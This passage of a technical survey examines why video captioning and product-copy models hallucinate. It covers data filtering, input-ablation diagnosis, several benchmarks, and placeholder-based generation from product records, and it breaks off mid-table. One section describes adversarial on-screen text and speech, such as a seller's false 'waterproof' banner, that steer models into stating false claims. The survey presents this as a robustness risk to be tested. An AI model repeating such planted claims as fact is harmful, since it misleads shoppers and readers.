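| Tags from two models | 66% | 4.5 | 36.1 |

Both kinds of tag made the text much more faithful, and neither removed much useful content. The fall in BLEU is probably not serious, since BLEU rewards matching the references, which contain the unsupported material. But these results come from small networks writing one-sentence biographies, and tags can only help if some training texts are reasonably clean. If every text in a collection names the brand, the model would learn to guess the brand even from the cleanest group.

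Kang and Hashimoto skip suspicious examples during training. They noticed that headlines that needed outside facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Their method first trains on all the data, so that the model learns to write fluently and its losses become informative. It then ignores the examples with the highest losses, updating the cut-off as training continues.

For headlines, they skipped 60% of the examples. If only 35% needed outside facts, the method must also have skipped more than a third of the headlines that the news text supported. They combined skipping with a selection step that generates many headlines and chooses one from the most probable 10% according to the model. Readers gave the resulting headlines a mean factuality score of 3.79, against 3.51 for a standard decoding method and 3.63 for the human headlines. The method reduced variety, with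 diversity scores of 0.98 for ordinary sampling, 0.88 for skipping alone and 0.12 for skipping with selection. The factuality ratings cover only the combination, so they don't show how much skipping contributes by itself.

Skipping the texts with the highest loss can go wrong in some cases, as the shoe example shows. When 70% of the texts omit the brand, the loss is 0.36 for texts without a brand, 1.71 for those that name A and 2.12 for those that name B. Dropping the worst 30% leaves only texts without a brand, as intended. But when every text names the brand, the loss is 0.51 for A and 0.92 for B. Dropping the worst 40% then removes every B shoe, and the model learns to predict brand A for every shoe with full confidence. It is still wrong for 40% of them, and its confidence no longer reflects the risk of error. Rare but well-supported details, such as an unusual fabric, could disappear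 in the same way.

### Fitting captions to what the model can see

A caption can match its source perfectly and still teach a model to guess. If the logo on a waistband is legible in the original video but not in the small frames that the model receives, those frames aren't enough to determine that the caption should include "Adidas".

In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) present KnowAda, a method that adjusts captions to the model that will learn from them. They tested it on images, but the steps could also apply to video. A language model turns each caption into questions, and the model about to be trained answers each one several times. One caption describes three limousines parked under a monorail. The model identified the monorail in six of ten attempts and counted the limousines correctly in four, which gives error rates of 40% and 60%. With a threshold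 of 50%, the monorail stays in the caption, and another language model changes "three limousines" to "vehicles".

The main experiments used a much stricter threshold of 20%. People then judged about 175 statements per model, from captions of 20 images. Each cell below gives the result for the original training captions, then for the adapted ones:

| Model and source of captions | Statements judged wrong | Details covered | Words per caption |
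|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, human | 33.4% → 17.1% | 48.1% → 31.8% | 109 → 55 |
| TinyLLaVA, human | 51.8% → 34.5% | 31.4% → 22.5% | 100 → 53 |
| PaliGemma, human | 20.4% → 18.3% | 43.2% → 38.9% | 62 → 65 |
| LLaVA-7B, Gemini | 19.3% → 15.8% | 65.3% → 47.4% | 79 → 54 |

In the first row, LLaVA's error rate halved, but its captions also became half as long and covered a third fewer details. Their shorter length doesn't fully explain the improvement, because KnowAda balanced accuracy and detail better than deleting sentences or asking Gemini to simplify the captions did. Models that started with fewer errors improved little. PaliGemma's two-point improvement could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

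The captions are also adapted to one model, and the three models tested had different blind spots, so a team that changes its model has to repeat the questions and the rewriting. For product copy, the method would remove a brand that the model can't recognise, which is safe but unhelpful to a seller who wants the brand in the text.

### Errors inherited from other models' captions

Many developers save money by having a stronger model write the training captions. The new model then learns the stronger model's mistakes along with its style. GPT-4V wrote the captions for ShareGPT4Video from still frames taken two seconds apart, and nobody checked them. Cen and colleagues found captions that mixed up left and right, described overlaid graphics as real objects, or described a moving camera as static. A model trained on these captions might learn to describe a moving camera as static even when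 it receives enough frames to detect the movement.

Such captions can also distort evaluation. Cen and colleagues advise against using the VDC benchmark to test detailed captions. If its reference texts contain details that a model typically invents, a system that makes the same mistakes may get credit for them.

Even accurate captions from a stronger model can lead a smaller model trained on them to hallucinate, the risk that KnowAda addresses, because they may describe details that the smaller one can't detect. Yanuka and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a smaller model to imitate GPT-4V significantly increased hallucination. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the stronger model the same frames, at the same resolution, as the smaller one.

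To remove the mistakes themselves, someone has to compare the captions with the video. In the process that Cen and colleagues developed, trained annotators first label important features of a clip, such as camera movement. A model drafts a caption of about 400 words from the video and the labels. A reviewer then writes a critique of what is wrong or missing, the model revises the caption, and these two steps repeat until the reviewer finds no more errors. Hallucinations were frequent in the drafts, even with the expert labels. The drafts received an average rating of 3.9 out of 5 and the finished captions 5.0, although a high final score is to be expected when revision continues until the reviewer is satisfied.

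The finished collection covers about 4,000 clips, averaging six seconds each. Cen and colleagues used the captions and critiques to train a version of the open model Qwen3-VL, which then outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro at captioning. The test came from the same project and followed the same detailed rules on what to describe, so it probably favoured the model that had learned them.

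## Finding the cause of errors in video descriptions

Training data explains why a model tends to invent details, but a developer fixing a false caption needs to know what caused that particular error. The sampled frames may have missed the event. If they captured it, the model may have described what usually happens instead, or taken a detail from another scene, a banner or the soundtrack. These causes can produce the same wrong sentence but need different fixes. For example, sampling more frames can recover a missed event but won't correct an error caused by a misleading banner.

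Huang and colleagues' classes, distortion and fabrication, describe an error but not its cause. To find the cause, the developer changes one part of the input, keeps everything else fixed and generates the caption again. If a caption wrongly calls a pair of trousers waterproof, and the word disappears when a grey box covers the banner at the bottom of the picture, the banner probably caused the error.

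One new caption isn't enough, because most systems choose their words partly at random. The developer needs a batch of captions from each version of the video, and compares how often the claim appears:

effect = share of captions with the claim, changed input − share with the claim, original input

| Change to the input | Telling result | Likely cause | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
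| Remove the video, keep the prompt | The claim still appears | Language prior | A hint in the prompt |
| Sample more frames | The claim disappears | Missed event | Lower resolution per frame hid a misleading detail |
| Supply frames from the relevant moment only | The claim disappears | The model relied on the wrong moment | Another scene supplied the detail |
| Insert an unrelated clip | New events appear, or the clip goes unmentioned | Pull towards one continuous story | Fewer frames for each scene |
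| Replace another scene | The claim disappears | Detail moved between scenes | That scene also set the expectation |
| Reorder, reverse or freeze the clip | The description doesn't change | Action inferred from objects | Too few frames to show the movement |
| Film an unusual event in the same setting | The usual event appears | Expectation from the scene | The frames missed the unusual event |
| Mute or replace the sound | The claim disappears or follows the new words | Sound overriding pictures | The sound was genuine evidence |
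| Cover or replace on-screen text | The same | Text overriding pictures | The text was genuine evidence |

Removing the video is the easiest of these tests. Some models will refuse to describe a missing video, so blank frames may work better. If a model still makes a claim without the video, the claim could have come from the language prior, though this doesn't prove that it did when the video was there. Correct statements can also come from the language prior. Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*, checked the evidence behind correct answers to questions about long videos and found that 42% to 65% of them could be unsupported by the footage. *VirtueBench* (2026) tests a related behaviour, whether a model reports that its visual input lacks the information it needs.

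### How many frames, and which ones

In ARGUS, more frames reduced omissions but didn't reliably reduce hallucination. One possible reason is that extra frames help little when they come from the wrong part of the video. Gong and colleagues separated the two factors with 2,522 questions about 227 videos. The median video lasted 26 minutes, but the median stretch containing the answer lasted 10 seconds. They took three systems and replaced the stretch of video each one examined, leaving the rest of the system alone:

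| Stretch supplied | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with the evidence | 46.6% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| The system's own choice | 34.1% | 35.9% | – |
| The whole video | 27.0% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| A random stretch of equal length | 29.0% | 31.4% | 30.6% |

Using the right stretch of video improved accuracy by 17 or 18 points over using a random one. Within the right stretch, dropping or replacing half of the frames changed accuracy by about 5 points at most. Replacing frames with plausible ones from elsewhere in the video reduced accuracy more than leaving them out. Making the stretch eight times too long barely reduced accuracy.

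These results are for question answering, so they don't transfer directly to descriptions. They still suggest checking where the sampled frames fall before adding more. Many errors remain unexplained, since all three systems got about half of the questions wrong even when given the evidence.

### Inserting a clip: the NOAH test

Lee and colleagues built NOAH to study another possible cause of errors, a model's tendency to favour a coherent story, which they call the narrative prior. This tendency might lead a model to leave out a scene that doesn't fit the story or invent one that does. In one of their examples, a model describing a vacuum cleaner commercial left out the shot of a noise meter.

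Each composite video is an ActivityNet video with a clip from another video inserted at the start, middle or end. The clip's content has high, medium or low similarity to the rest. The 1,000 original videos each contain at least four separate events and have nine versions, one for each combination of similarity and position. The resulting 9,000 composites average 199 seconds and about six events. The inserted clip is between an eighth and a half as long as the original video, so that frame sampling won't skip it.

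A judge model, GPT-4o, compared each caption with the annotated events. At caption level, NOAH counts the captions with at least one hallucinated event, whether invented or misdescribed. At event level, it calculates

event hallucination rate = average over captions of (hallucinated events / all events in the caption)

and does the same for omissions, with separate rates for the original events and the inserted one.

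| Model | Frames | Captions with a hallucinated event | Hallucinated events | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-3-Video 4B | 8 | 88.8% | 49.3% | 59.8% | 69.2% |
| Video-LLaVA 7B | 8 | 76.6% | 52.4% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 8 | 82.0% | 51.4% | 71.1% | 82.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 8 | 70.9% | 27.8% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| LongVA 7B | 16 | 71.7% | 36.3% | 49.0% | 67.3% |
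| mPLUG-Owl3 7B | 16 | 79.6% | 33.1% | 52.6% | 51.7% |
| ST-LLM 7B | 64 | 83.5% | 42.8% | 58.4% | 68.6% |
| Video-LLaMA3 2B | 128 | 86.0% | 35.8% | 44.8% | 53.7% |
| Video-LLaMA3 7B | 128 | 75.1% | 27.4% | 42.0% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 128 | 80.4% | 32.9% | 46.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 128 | 67.0% | 22.3% | 37.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 128 | 73.6% | 22.3% | 20.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 128 | 70.5% | 24.7% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
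| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 44.2% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 128 | 49.4% | 13.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% |

The open models left out at least one original event in between 83% and nearly 100% of their captions, Gemini in 57% and GPT-4o in 86%. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave mostly lower rates but ranked the models in much the same order.

These results don't show that the insertions caused the errors. To test whether they did, Lee and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on three models. Each model described the original video from eight frames, then the composite from the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. Each also described the inserted clip alone from eight frames.

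| Model | Hallucinated events, original → composite | Original events omitted, original → composite | Inserted events omitted, clip alone → composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 48.3% → 52.3% | 76.4% → 79.2% | 80.8% → 90.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 46.3% → 47.9% | 69.9% → 67.8% | 68.4% → 83.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.9% → 26.6% | 52.2% → 46.9% | 56.0% → 58.4% |

Lee and colleagues read the first column of results as direct evidence that narrative priors drive hallucination. But inserting a clip raised the hallucination rate by only 1.6 to 4.0 points, and the rates for the original videos were already at least 92% of those for the composites. In Video-LLaVA's captions, insertion increased the number of hallucinated events in 33% of cases and reduced it in 28%. Most of the errors therefore didn't depend on an inserted clip. Some may still come from a tendency to describe a continuous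 story, since the original videos also contain several events, but this comparison can't measure how many.

The tendency to omit the inserted clip looks stronger, at 10 points for Video-LLaVA and 15 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. But the clip had eight frames when shown alone and only one in the composite, and a model may well fail to recognise an event from a single frame, regardless of the surrounding story. A fairer control would show the same single frame alone, or insert a clip that continues the original action.

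Changing the number of frames gives mixed results. With mPLUG-Owl3, going from 8 frames to 64 cut hallucinated events from 36.7% to 21.5% and omissions of the inserted clip from 57.2% to 33.6%. Lee and colleagues infer that sparse frames make a model rely on the story, though missing evidence would also explain these figures. LLaVA-NeXT-Video provides better evidence for their inference. Its hallucination rate fell from 43.1% at 8 frames to 34.4% at 32, then rose to 36.7% at 64, but it omitted about three-quarters of the inserted events at every setting. With 64 evenly spaced frames, at least seven would have come from the inserted clip, and the model omitted only 47% of the original events at that setting.

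NOAH's yes/no questions also help to separate failures to recognise events from failures to describe them. Qwen2.5-VL 7B correctly answered 97% of the question pairs about whether the inserted event was present, yet its captions omitted 35% of those events, so it could evidently recognise many of the events it left out. It also omitted 37% of the original events, which looks more like a general tendency to write incomplete captions than a bias against events that don't fit the story. Other questions tested whether models would reject made-up events that suited the story. Qwen2.5-VL 72B answered 80% of these pairs correctly and GPT-4o 47%.

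LLaVA-OneVision left out the inserted clip more often when it resembled the rest of the video. This also fits poorly with the theory that models leave out clips that don't fit the story, since they should then have left out dissimilar clips most often. The model may have merged similar scenes into one.

### Usual events in familiar scenes

A model that associates bicycles with riding may describe a person beside a bicycle as riding it. *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tests how far such associations override what the video shows, using 400 clips and 711 questions. Some clips show a rare event throughout, such as people standing in the traffic lane while a car is on the pedestrian crossing. Others combine ordinary and unexpected events, such as a woman on a paddleboard falling into the water. A third group shows everyday events, with questions that suggest a different everyday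 event. Three annotators had to agree that the rare events were rare, and software blurred any printed captions so that models couldn't read the answer from them.

| Model | Yes/no questions | Descriptions, rare event throughout | Descriptions, common and rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 58.7% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4% | 49.5% | 39.9% |
| VILA | 63.3% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 64.8% | 9.2% | 4.7% |

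People answered almost every question correctly. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested on objects recognised them about as well as people did, so they recognised the bicycle but got the event wrong. This is good evidence that expectation causes the errors, and later models still make them. Gemini 3 Pro, as noted earlier, described the event correctly in 65% of the clips with rare events throughout.

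Expectation may not explain all the errors, though. The commercial models received only eight frames per clip, and a fall into the water can happen between two of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that common events distract the model in the mixed clips, but a brief accident is also easier to miss than something odd that lasts the whole clip. Giving the models the frames that show the fall would help separate these explanations. The misleading questions have a different weakness, because the right answer is always "no". ShareGPT4Video got 7% of them right, but a model could score that low simply by agreeing with nearly everything. To find out whether a model is relying on expectation or just tends to agree, a tester would also have to ask about unlikely events that didn't happen.

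### Details moved between scenes

In a long video, a model can identify a detail correctly but attach it to the wrong scene. *ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news programme in which a presenter holds papers and a later item mentions Starbucks. When asked whether the presenter is holding a Starbucks cup, the model answers yes.

The test uses 200 videos, averaging 11 minutes, each made up of distinct events such as news items or goals. For each event tested, a model receives one correct caption and two false ones, and must classify each as totally correct or not. One false caption includes a detail from elsewhere in the video, and the other includes a detail found nowhere in it. In one football video, Maxi Meza heads the ball into the goal. One false caption instead names Driussi, who appears in another event, and the other names Gabriel Batistuta. Qwen2.5-VL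 72B classified the Driussi caption as correct and the Batistuta caption as incorrect.

A model passes a pair when it accepts the correct caption and rejects the false one. If moved details are a problem, it should fail more often on borrowed details than on invented ones. Lu and colleagues estimate the share of failures that this accounts for:

share = (accuracy on invented details − accuracy on borrowed details) / (1 − accuracy on borrowed details)

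For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, average accuracy was 22.0% on invented details and 14.4% on borrowed ones:

(0.220 − 0.144) / (1 − 0.144) ≈ 9%

For visual details such as colours and on-screen text, the figures were 26.0% and 10.2%, which gives 18%. These details change quickly from scene to scene, so a model has more chances to mix them up.

The overall share was at most about 9% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can't be compared fairly because it drafted the test's captions. By this measure, moved details are a real but minor cause of errors. Most of the failures also happened with invented details. GPT-4o passed 8.7% of the pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. It received 50 frames per video, or about one every 13 seconds. Many models also tend to give both captions in a pair the same answer.

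Averages can also hide the problem. Qwen2.5-VL 32B has a share of only 0.2% because two opposite effects cancel out. Its accuracy was 8 points lower on borrowed visual details than on invented ones, but 8 points higher on borrowed general statements, such as who is winning. Gong and colleagues got a slightly negative share for EVA, but it passed only 0.6% of the pairs, which left almost nothing to compare.

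These errors made up a larger share of failures in videos with more events, while length alone had no consistent effect. Using more frames usually improved accuracy but also raised the share. Lu and colleagues think extra frames give the model more details to confuse. The share can also rise just because other failures become rarer, so a higher share is not a reason to use fewer frames.

The supplement to *ELV-Halluc* compares these results with other benchmarks. Models with fewer moved details tended to do better at finding when an event occurs (a rank correlation of 0.74), while the correlations with scores on general tests of video understanding were below 0.2. This suggests testing the model on the scene alone. If it describes the scene correctly then, but wrongly as part of the full video, the detail probably came from another scene.

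### Opening or closing

A still picture of a hand on a book doesn't show whether the book is opening or closing. In *MHBench*, Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed 11 models 100 short clips of single actions, each played forwards, backwards and as a frozen image. They asked whether each version showed the original action, and no model answered correctly for all three versions of any clip.

Reversed footage can look unnatural, so the full benchmark uses real recordings. Its 1,200 clips cover 20 kinds of action and are split equally among the action, its opposite, and an unfinished attempt or still scene. Models answered two yes/no questions about each clip and got both right for between 0% and 33.5% of clips, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

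Much of this reflects a preference for one answer. Valley2 correctly answered 97.2% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 0.1% of those whose answer was "no", while PLLaVA mostly said "no". When Kong and colleagues offered a choice between the action, its opposite and neither, VideoChat2-Mistral reached an F1 score of 50.1, compared with 33.3 for guessing. So it could detect some motion, even though it answered both yes/no questions correctly for only 19% of the clips. All 11 models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

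A developer can reverse a clip of someone closing a pocket and ask the model for a new description. If the model still writes "closes", it is probably inferring the action from the hand and the zip rather than from the motion. Some decoding methods, described in a later section, use the contrast between the original and reversed clips to reduce such errors.

### Text and speech that anyone can add

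On-screen text is part of the source, but it is easy to fake. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the text contradicts the video. Their benchmark, VisualTextTrap, has 6,057 samples in three conditions: no added text, text that agrees with the video, and text that contradicts it. In one sample, a person opens a refrigerator twice, but the text gives the number as three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the false text, and software added it to every frame.

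Models then answered multiple-choice questions with four options, one of which matched the false text. The table gives their accuracy with that text on screen, for clips from three existing collections:

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5 241B | 49.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
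| Qwen3-VL 30B | 27.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |

Some of these errors would have happened without the text, because the questions are hard. But Qwen3-VL 8B scored 12.1% on the TemporalBench clips, and a model that merely couldn't follow the video would score about 25% by guessing, so the text was steering it to the wrong option. VisualTextTrap doesn't test descriptions. They may be less vulnerable, because no list of options repeats the false claim and the model can write "a banner says" instead of stating the claim as fact. But they may also be more vulnerable, because nothing in the request directs the model to the pictures.

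Speech can mislead in the same way. *SVHalluc* (2026) found that what people say in a video can induce false descriptions, and that most advanced audio-visual models struggle to match speech with what is on screen. Speech is riskier than a sound such as a dog's bark because it can state a complete false claim. *AVHBench* (2024) also tests for errors that cross between sound and pictures. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues) does so for first-person video, with 1,400 videos and 8,000 questions designed to provoke mistakes about what can be seen or heard.

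Comparing the original video with a muted copy and with a copy whose speech makes a different claim helps show whether sound misled the model. If the description changes to match the new speech while the pictures stay the same, the model is treating speech as fact. Muting alone can't show that sound misled the model, since it also removes genuine evidence.

For a publisher, this is a problem of robustness as well as average accuracy, because anyone who controls the footage can put a false statement into the description. A seller can print "100% waterproof" along the edge of a product video, and the shop's system may repeat it as the shop's own claim. A driver can say "he went through a red light" within range of a dashboard camera. False statements can also get in by accident, as in the police report containing film dialogue (see the section on human review).

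An ordinary sample of videos will rarely contain false text or speech meant to mislead the model, so a low average error rate is weak evidence that the model can handle it. The team has to add false text and speech to some of its own clips and count how often the descriptions repeat the false claims as fact. It should vary the wording and position of these additions, because a dishonest uploader can try several versions and keep the one that works.

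### Diagnosing one caption

Here is an invented case. A shop has a 60-second video, from which the model receives 30 frames and the sound. A man in grey sweatpants turns slowly on a running track. A woman then holds up a black jacket and closes its zip pocket, and finally the man sits on a bench. A presenter says that the sweatpants are "made for a jog round the park", and a banner announces a spring sale. The model writes:

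> A man in grey sweatpants jogs around a running track, then closes the zip on his side pocket.

He never jogs, and the sweatpants have no zips. The developer generates 20 captions from each version of the video and counts both errors:

| Version | "Jogs" | "Closes the zip" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 14 |
| Blank frames, no sound | 3 | 0 |
| 120 frames instead of 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Banner covered | 16 | 13 |
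| Sound removed | 5 | 14 |
| Presenter talks about delivery instead | 4 | 13 |
| Jacket scene replaced by a shoe, same length | 15 | 1 |
| Sound removed, man filmed against a plain wall | 0 | 14 |

With only 20 captions per version, small differences mean nothing. Removing the sound reduced "jogs" from 80% to 25%, and the margin of error for that difference is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.26

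or 26 points. The drop of 55 points is well outside it, while a change from 16 captions to 15 is not.

The captions mentioned jogging mainly because of what the presenter said. They almost never mentioned it when she talked about delivery, so the presence of a voice alone doesn't explain the error. Without sound, five captions still mentioned jogging, probably because of the running track, since none did when the man stood against a plain wall. The track's role is less certain, and the developer should generate more captions before relying on this explanation.

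The jacket scene caused the captions to mention a zip by mistake. Quadrupling the frames didn't help, so a missed event is an unlikely cause. A language prior is also unlikely, because captions for the blank version never mentioned a zip. When the developer replaced the jacket scene with an equally long shot of a shoe, the error disappeared from all but one caption. The developer didn't simply cut the scene because the man would have appeared in more of the 30 frames if the video were shorter.

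To fix the error about the zip, the developer could have the model describe each scene separately before combining the descriptions. To fix the error about the jogging, the model could describe the actions from a muted copy, then add the presenter's claims and attribute them to her. The developer would need to count errors again on other videos after either change, since a model that sees one scene at a time may mistake the man on the bench for a new person.

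## Supplying checked facts to the model as structured input

A shop usually knows the brand and fabric of its trousers even if the video doesn't show them. In the example of the two similar-looking shoes, a correct brand field removed the error as long as the model used it. Whether a model uses a field depends partly on how the developer supplies it. The developer can list the fields in the prompt, build a way of copying them into the model, decide before the model starts writing which ones to mention, or have the model write placeholders that software later fills in.

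### Listing the fields in the prompt

The simplest method is to put the flattened record into the prompt next to the video. *TennisExpert* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in tennis commentary, using 40,523 clips of single rallies from 202 matches. For each clip, software recorded the score, the shots played, and the positions of the players and the ball. A judge model compared each commentary with a reference text and scored its accuracy out of 20.

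| Input to Qwen3-VL-8B | No tennis training | Trained on tennis commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.70 | 4.10 |
| Video and record | 7.86 | 10.84 |
| The same, plus recent rallies | – | 15.49 |
| The same, plus match statistics so far | – | 15.79 |

Adding the record helped more than training did. With the record and no training, this small model also beat every commercial model that Liu and colleagues tested on the video alone. The best of those, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 5.31.

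The comparison favours the record, though, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference texts from match data, including the score and the shots. A model that receives similar data can produce text that agrees with those texts more easily. The record is also not an independent source. Software extracts it from the same video and sometimes gets the shots wrong.

For product copy, the closest evidence is the property-listing study described earlier, in which the system that received the facts directly hallucinated less.

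### Copying values from the input

Older neural networks often replaced a rare word, such as an unfamiliar brand, with a common one. A copying mechanism lets the network repeat a word from the input instead of choosing one from its vocabulary. At JD.com, Zhang and colleagues used one in their product-copy system. The probability of the next word is

P(word) = g × V(word) + (1 − g) × C(word)

Here V is the word's probability under the vocabulary distribution, C is its probability under the copying mechanism, and g is the weight the network assigns to V at this step.

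In an invented example, the vocabulary gives "Nike" a probability of 0.5 and "Adidas" 0.3, while the copying mechanism gives "Adidas" 0.9 and "Nike" 0. If the vocabulary's weight, g, is 0.3, "Adidas" gets 0.72 and "Nike" 0.15. If g is 0.9, "Adidas" gets 0.36 and "Nike" 0.45, so the wrong brand is more likely even though the right one is in the input. Copying makes it easier for the network to write a correct value but doesn't force it to, so JD.com's system could still describe the iPhone 11 as having a camera it doesn't have. Current language models can repeat values from a prompt without a separate copying mechanism, but they aren't forced to either.

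*Stick to Facts*, first published in 2019, introduces FPDG, a generator designed to focus on the right keyword. In a preliminary check, 48% of the descriptions from a standard network were unfaithful to the product's attributes. FPDG was trained on 404,000 descriptions, each paired with about ten keywords. Software labels every keyword with a type, such as brand or colour. Before generating each word, FPDG predicts the word's type, then gives more weight to keywords of that type. If it predicts a brand, it gives more weight to "Prada" and less to "leisure". Its first prediction of the type was right 64% of the time, even when it received the correct preceding text.

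Three people rated 100 descriptions for fidelity on a scale from 1 to 3. FPDG averaged 2.38, and a network with an ordinary copying mechanism averaged 1.91. The study reports this as a 25% increase in fidelity, which is the relative increase in the average rating, not a fall in the error rate. The study doesn't give an error rate for FPDG to compare with the 48%.

The study also presents the zip in FPDG's description of a Prada backpack as faithful, although the input keywords don't mention one. The description praises both the zip and the bag's solid colour, which is also missing from the keywords. The human description mentions both features, so they are probably true. But FPDG couldn't have learned them from its input, and the same guesses might be wrong for another Prada bag.

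### Choosing the fields before writing

A record usually contains more than the text needs. Content planning means deciding which facts to mention, and in what order, before writing the sentences. For the sweatpants, a plan might list the brand, material, stripes, pockets and intended buyer, in that order. A person or program can check the plan against the record in seconds, and later compare the finished text with the plan to find omissions.

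The E-MMAD system derives a simple plan from the seller's one-line summary by ranking the fields in the order their values appear in it. The summary for the sweatpants mentions men before cotton, so the intended buyer would rank above the material. FPDG plans only one word ahead, so it can select a suitable keyword but not the content of the whole description.

A plan can also control when the model adds background facts. *Towards Automatic Soccer Commentary Generation with Knowledge-Enhanced Visual Reasoning* (Jin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found such facts in 15% of televised football commentary but only 3% of live text commentary. Television commentators used them mostly around goals, corners and cards. A system that added a statistic to every pass would sound unnatural and have many more chances to make a factual error.

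None of these studies measures how much planning alone reduces errors.

### Placeholders on the sweatpants listing

With placeholders, the model writes a field's name instead of its value, and software then fills in the value from the record. Zhang and colleagues, who developed E-MMAD (a different group from the one at JD.com), call this conceptualization.

They first prepare the training texts. For each listing, software looks for phrases in the copy that match a value in the record. "Adidas" matches the brand field and "pure cotton" matches the material field, so the beginning of the sweatpants copy becomes:

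> The BRAND pants are made of high-quality MATERIAL fabric

The copy also contains "men", but the record has "Youth men", so an exact search doesn't replace it with a placeholder. "Breathable" stays too, because no field contains it. A model trained on this text will use placeholders for the brand and material, but will still learn to call trousers breathable.

After training, the model might write this for a new listing:

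> Relax in these BRAND sweatpants in soft MATERIAL, made for CROWD OBJECT.

Software then fills in the fields:

> Relax in these Adidas sweatpants in soft Pure cotton, made for Youth men.

The language prior can no longer change the brand, because the value in the record replaces BRAND however many Nike advertisements the model has seen. This also works for a brand that didn't exist when the model was trained. The grammar needs some tidying, which is best done with fixed rules, since a second language model could change the facts again.

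Several errors can still get through. If the seller typed "Pure cotton" for a polyester blend, the software copies the mistake. If a jacket has separate fields for the shell and the lining, the model can choose the wrong one and produce a fluent but false sentence. It can also write "Nike" directly instead of using a placeholder.

E-MMAD's model receives the names of the fields but not their values, so it can't adapt the rest of the sentence to the fabric. It might write "soft MATERIAL" whether the fabric is cotton or stiff canvas.

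### Placeholders with language models

Large language models can receive the values in a record and still write placeholders for them. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, give the model a record and ask it to write a field's name in double curly brackets wherever the value belongs. Software fills in the values and links each one to its field, so a reader can see where it came from. The model can also write a small calculation, such as the sum of two fields, for the software to carry out.

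GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 20 basketball reports, and more than 99% of the references in them pointed to the right field. Matching values in ordinary text to fields afterwards found the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because a number such as 30 can appear in many cells of a box score. In a separate test, the references cut the average time people needed to check a text by 20%.

The method makes the text less fluent or requires more computing. When GPT-4 wrote basketball reports with placeholders and no examples, its BLEU score was 2.24, compared with 4.94 for ordinary text. Having it write an ordinary draft and then convert it raised the score to 4.66 but used about twice as many tokens. In up to 4% of the texts, at least one reference failed and appeared as "undefined". A shop should block such texts automatically.

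Another difficulty in football commentary is that the record lists the players, but only the video shows who took the shot. Earlier systems wrote "PLAYER" and "TEAM" in place of names. Jin and colleagues' system, GameSight, replaces these placeholders with names using the video, faces, shirt numbers and the current line-up.

| System | Right player |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before training | 35.9% |
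| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no special training | 52.6% |
| GameSight (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained for the task) | 71.1% |
| Three expert commentators, on five matches | 96.3% |

GameSight fills name placeholders with players from the line-up. This keeps out players who aren't in the match, but it still names the wrong player in 29% of clips.

GameSight then adds facts from a running record of the match. Statements about goals were correct 98.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% for other events, such as fouls and corners. The score is a stored field, but the model has to count the fouls itself. These totals are more reliable if software calculates them and adds them to the record before the model writes.

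### What the E-MMAD experiments found

E-MMAD contains 120,984 products in 4,863 categories, with 3,876 different field names. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that combines features from the video frames, the seller's summary and the field names, then writes the copy one token at a time. They also trained versions with parts of the input missing:

| Input | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Video, summary and record | 7.2 | 29.1 |
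| Without the summary | 5.5 | 25.3 |
| Without the video | 4.9 | 23.7 |
| Without the record | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| Video only | 2.1 | 13.2 |

Removing the record lowered CIDEr the most, by 13.4 points, compared with 5.4 for removing the video. But these scores measure overlap with the merchant's copy, not accuracy. A system that receives the record also has an advantage because the dataset includes only listings whose copy uses more than five words from the record.

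Placeholders raised CIDEr from 27.3 to 29.1 in English and from 12.4 to 15.3 in Chinese. The versions without placeholders also received the attributes in no particular order, so some of this gain may come from ranking them.

Zhang and colleagues devised the "hard homologous metric" to measure faithfulness. It counts the attribute words from the merchant's copy that appear in the generated text, and treats these as correct. A generated text that contradicts the merchant's copy on a core attribute, such as the brand, colour, material, intended buyer or season, counts as an error. Everything else is "unknown". The last column below is a new calculation that leaves out the unknown cases.

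| System | Placeholders | Correct | Error | Unknown | Errors among settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACF, a video captioner | no | 5.0% | 38.0% | 57.0% | 88% |
| NACF | yes | 10.9% | 29.0% | 60.1% | 73% |
| CPM, a text generator | no | 9.8% | 30.0% | 60.2% | 75% |
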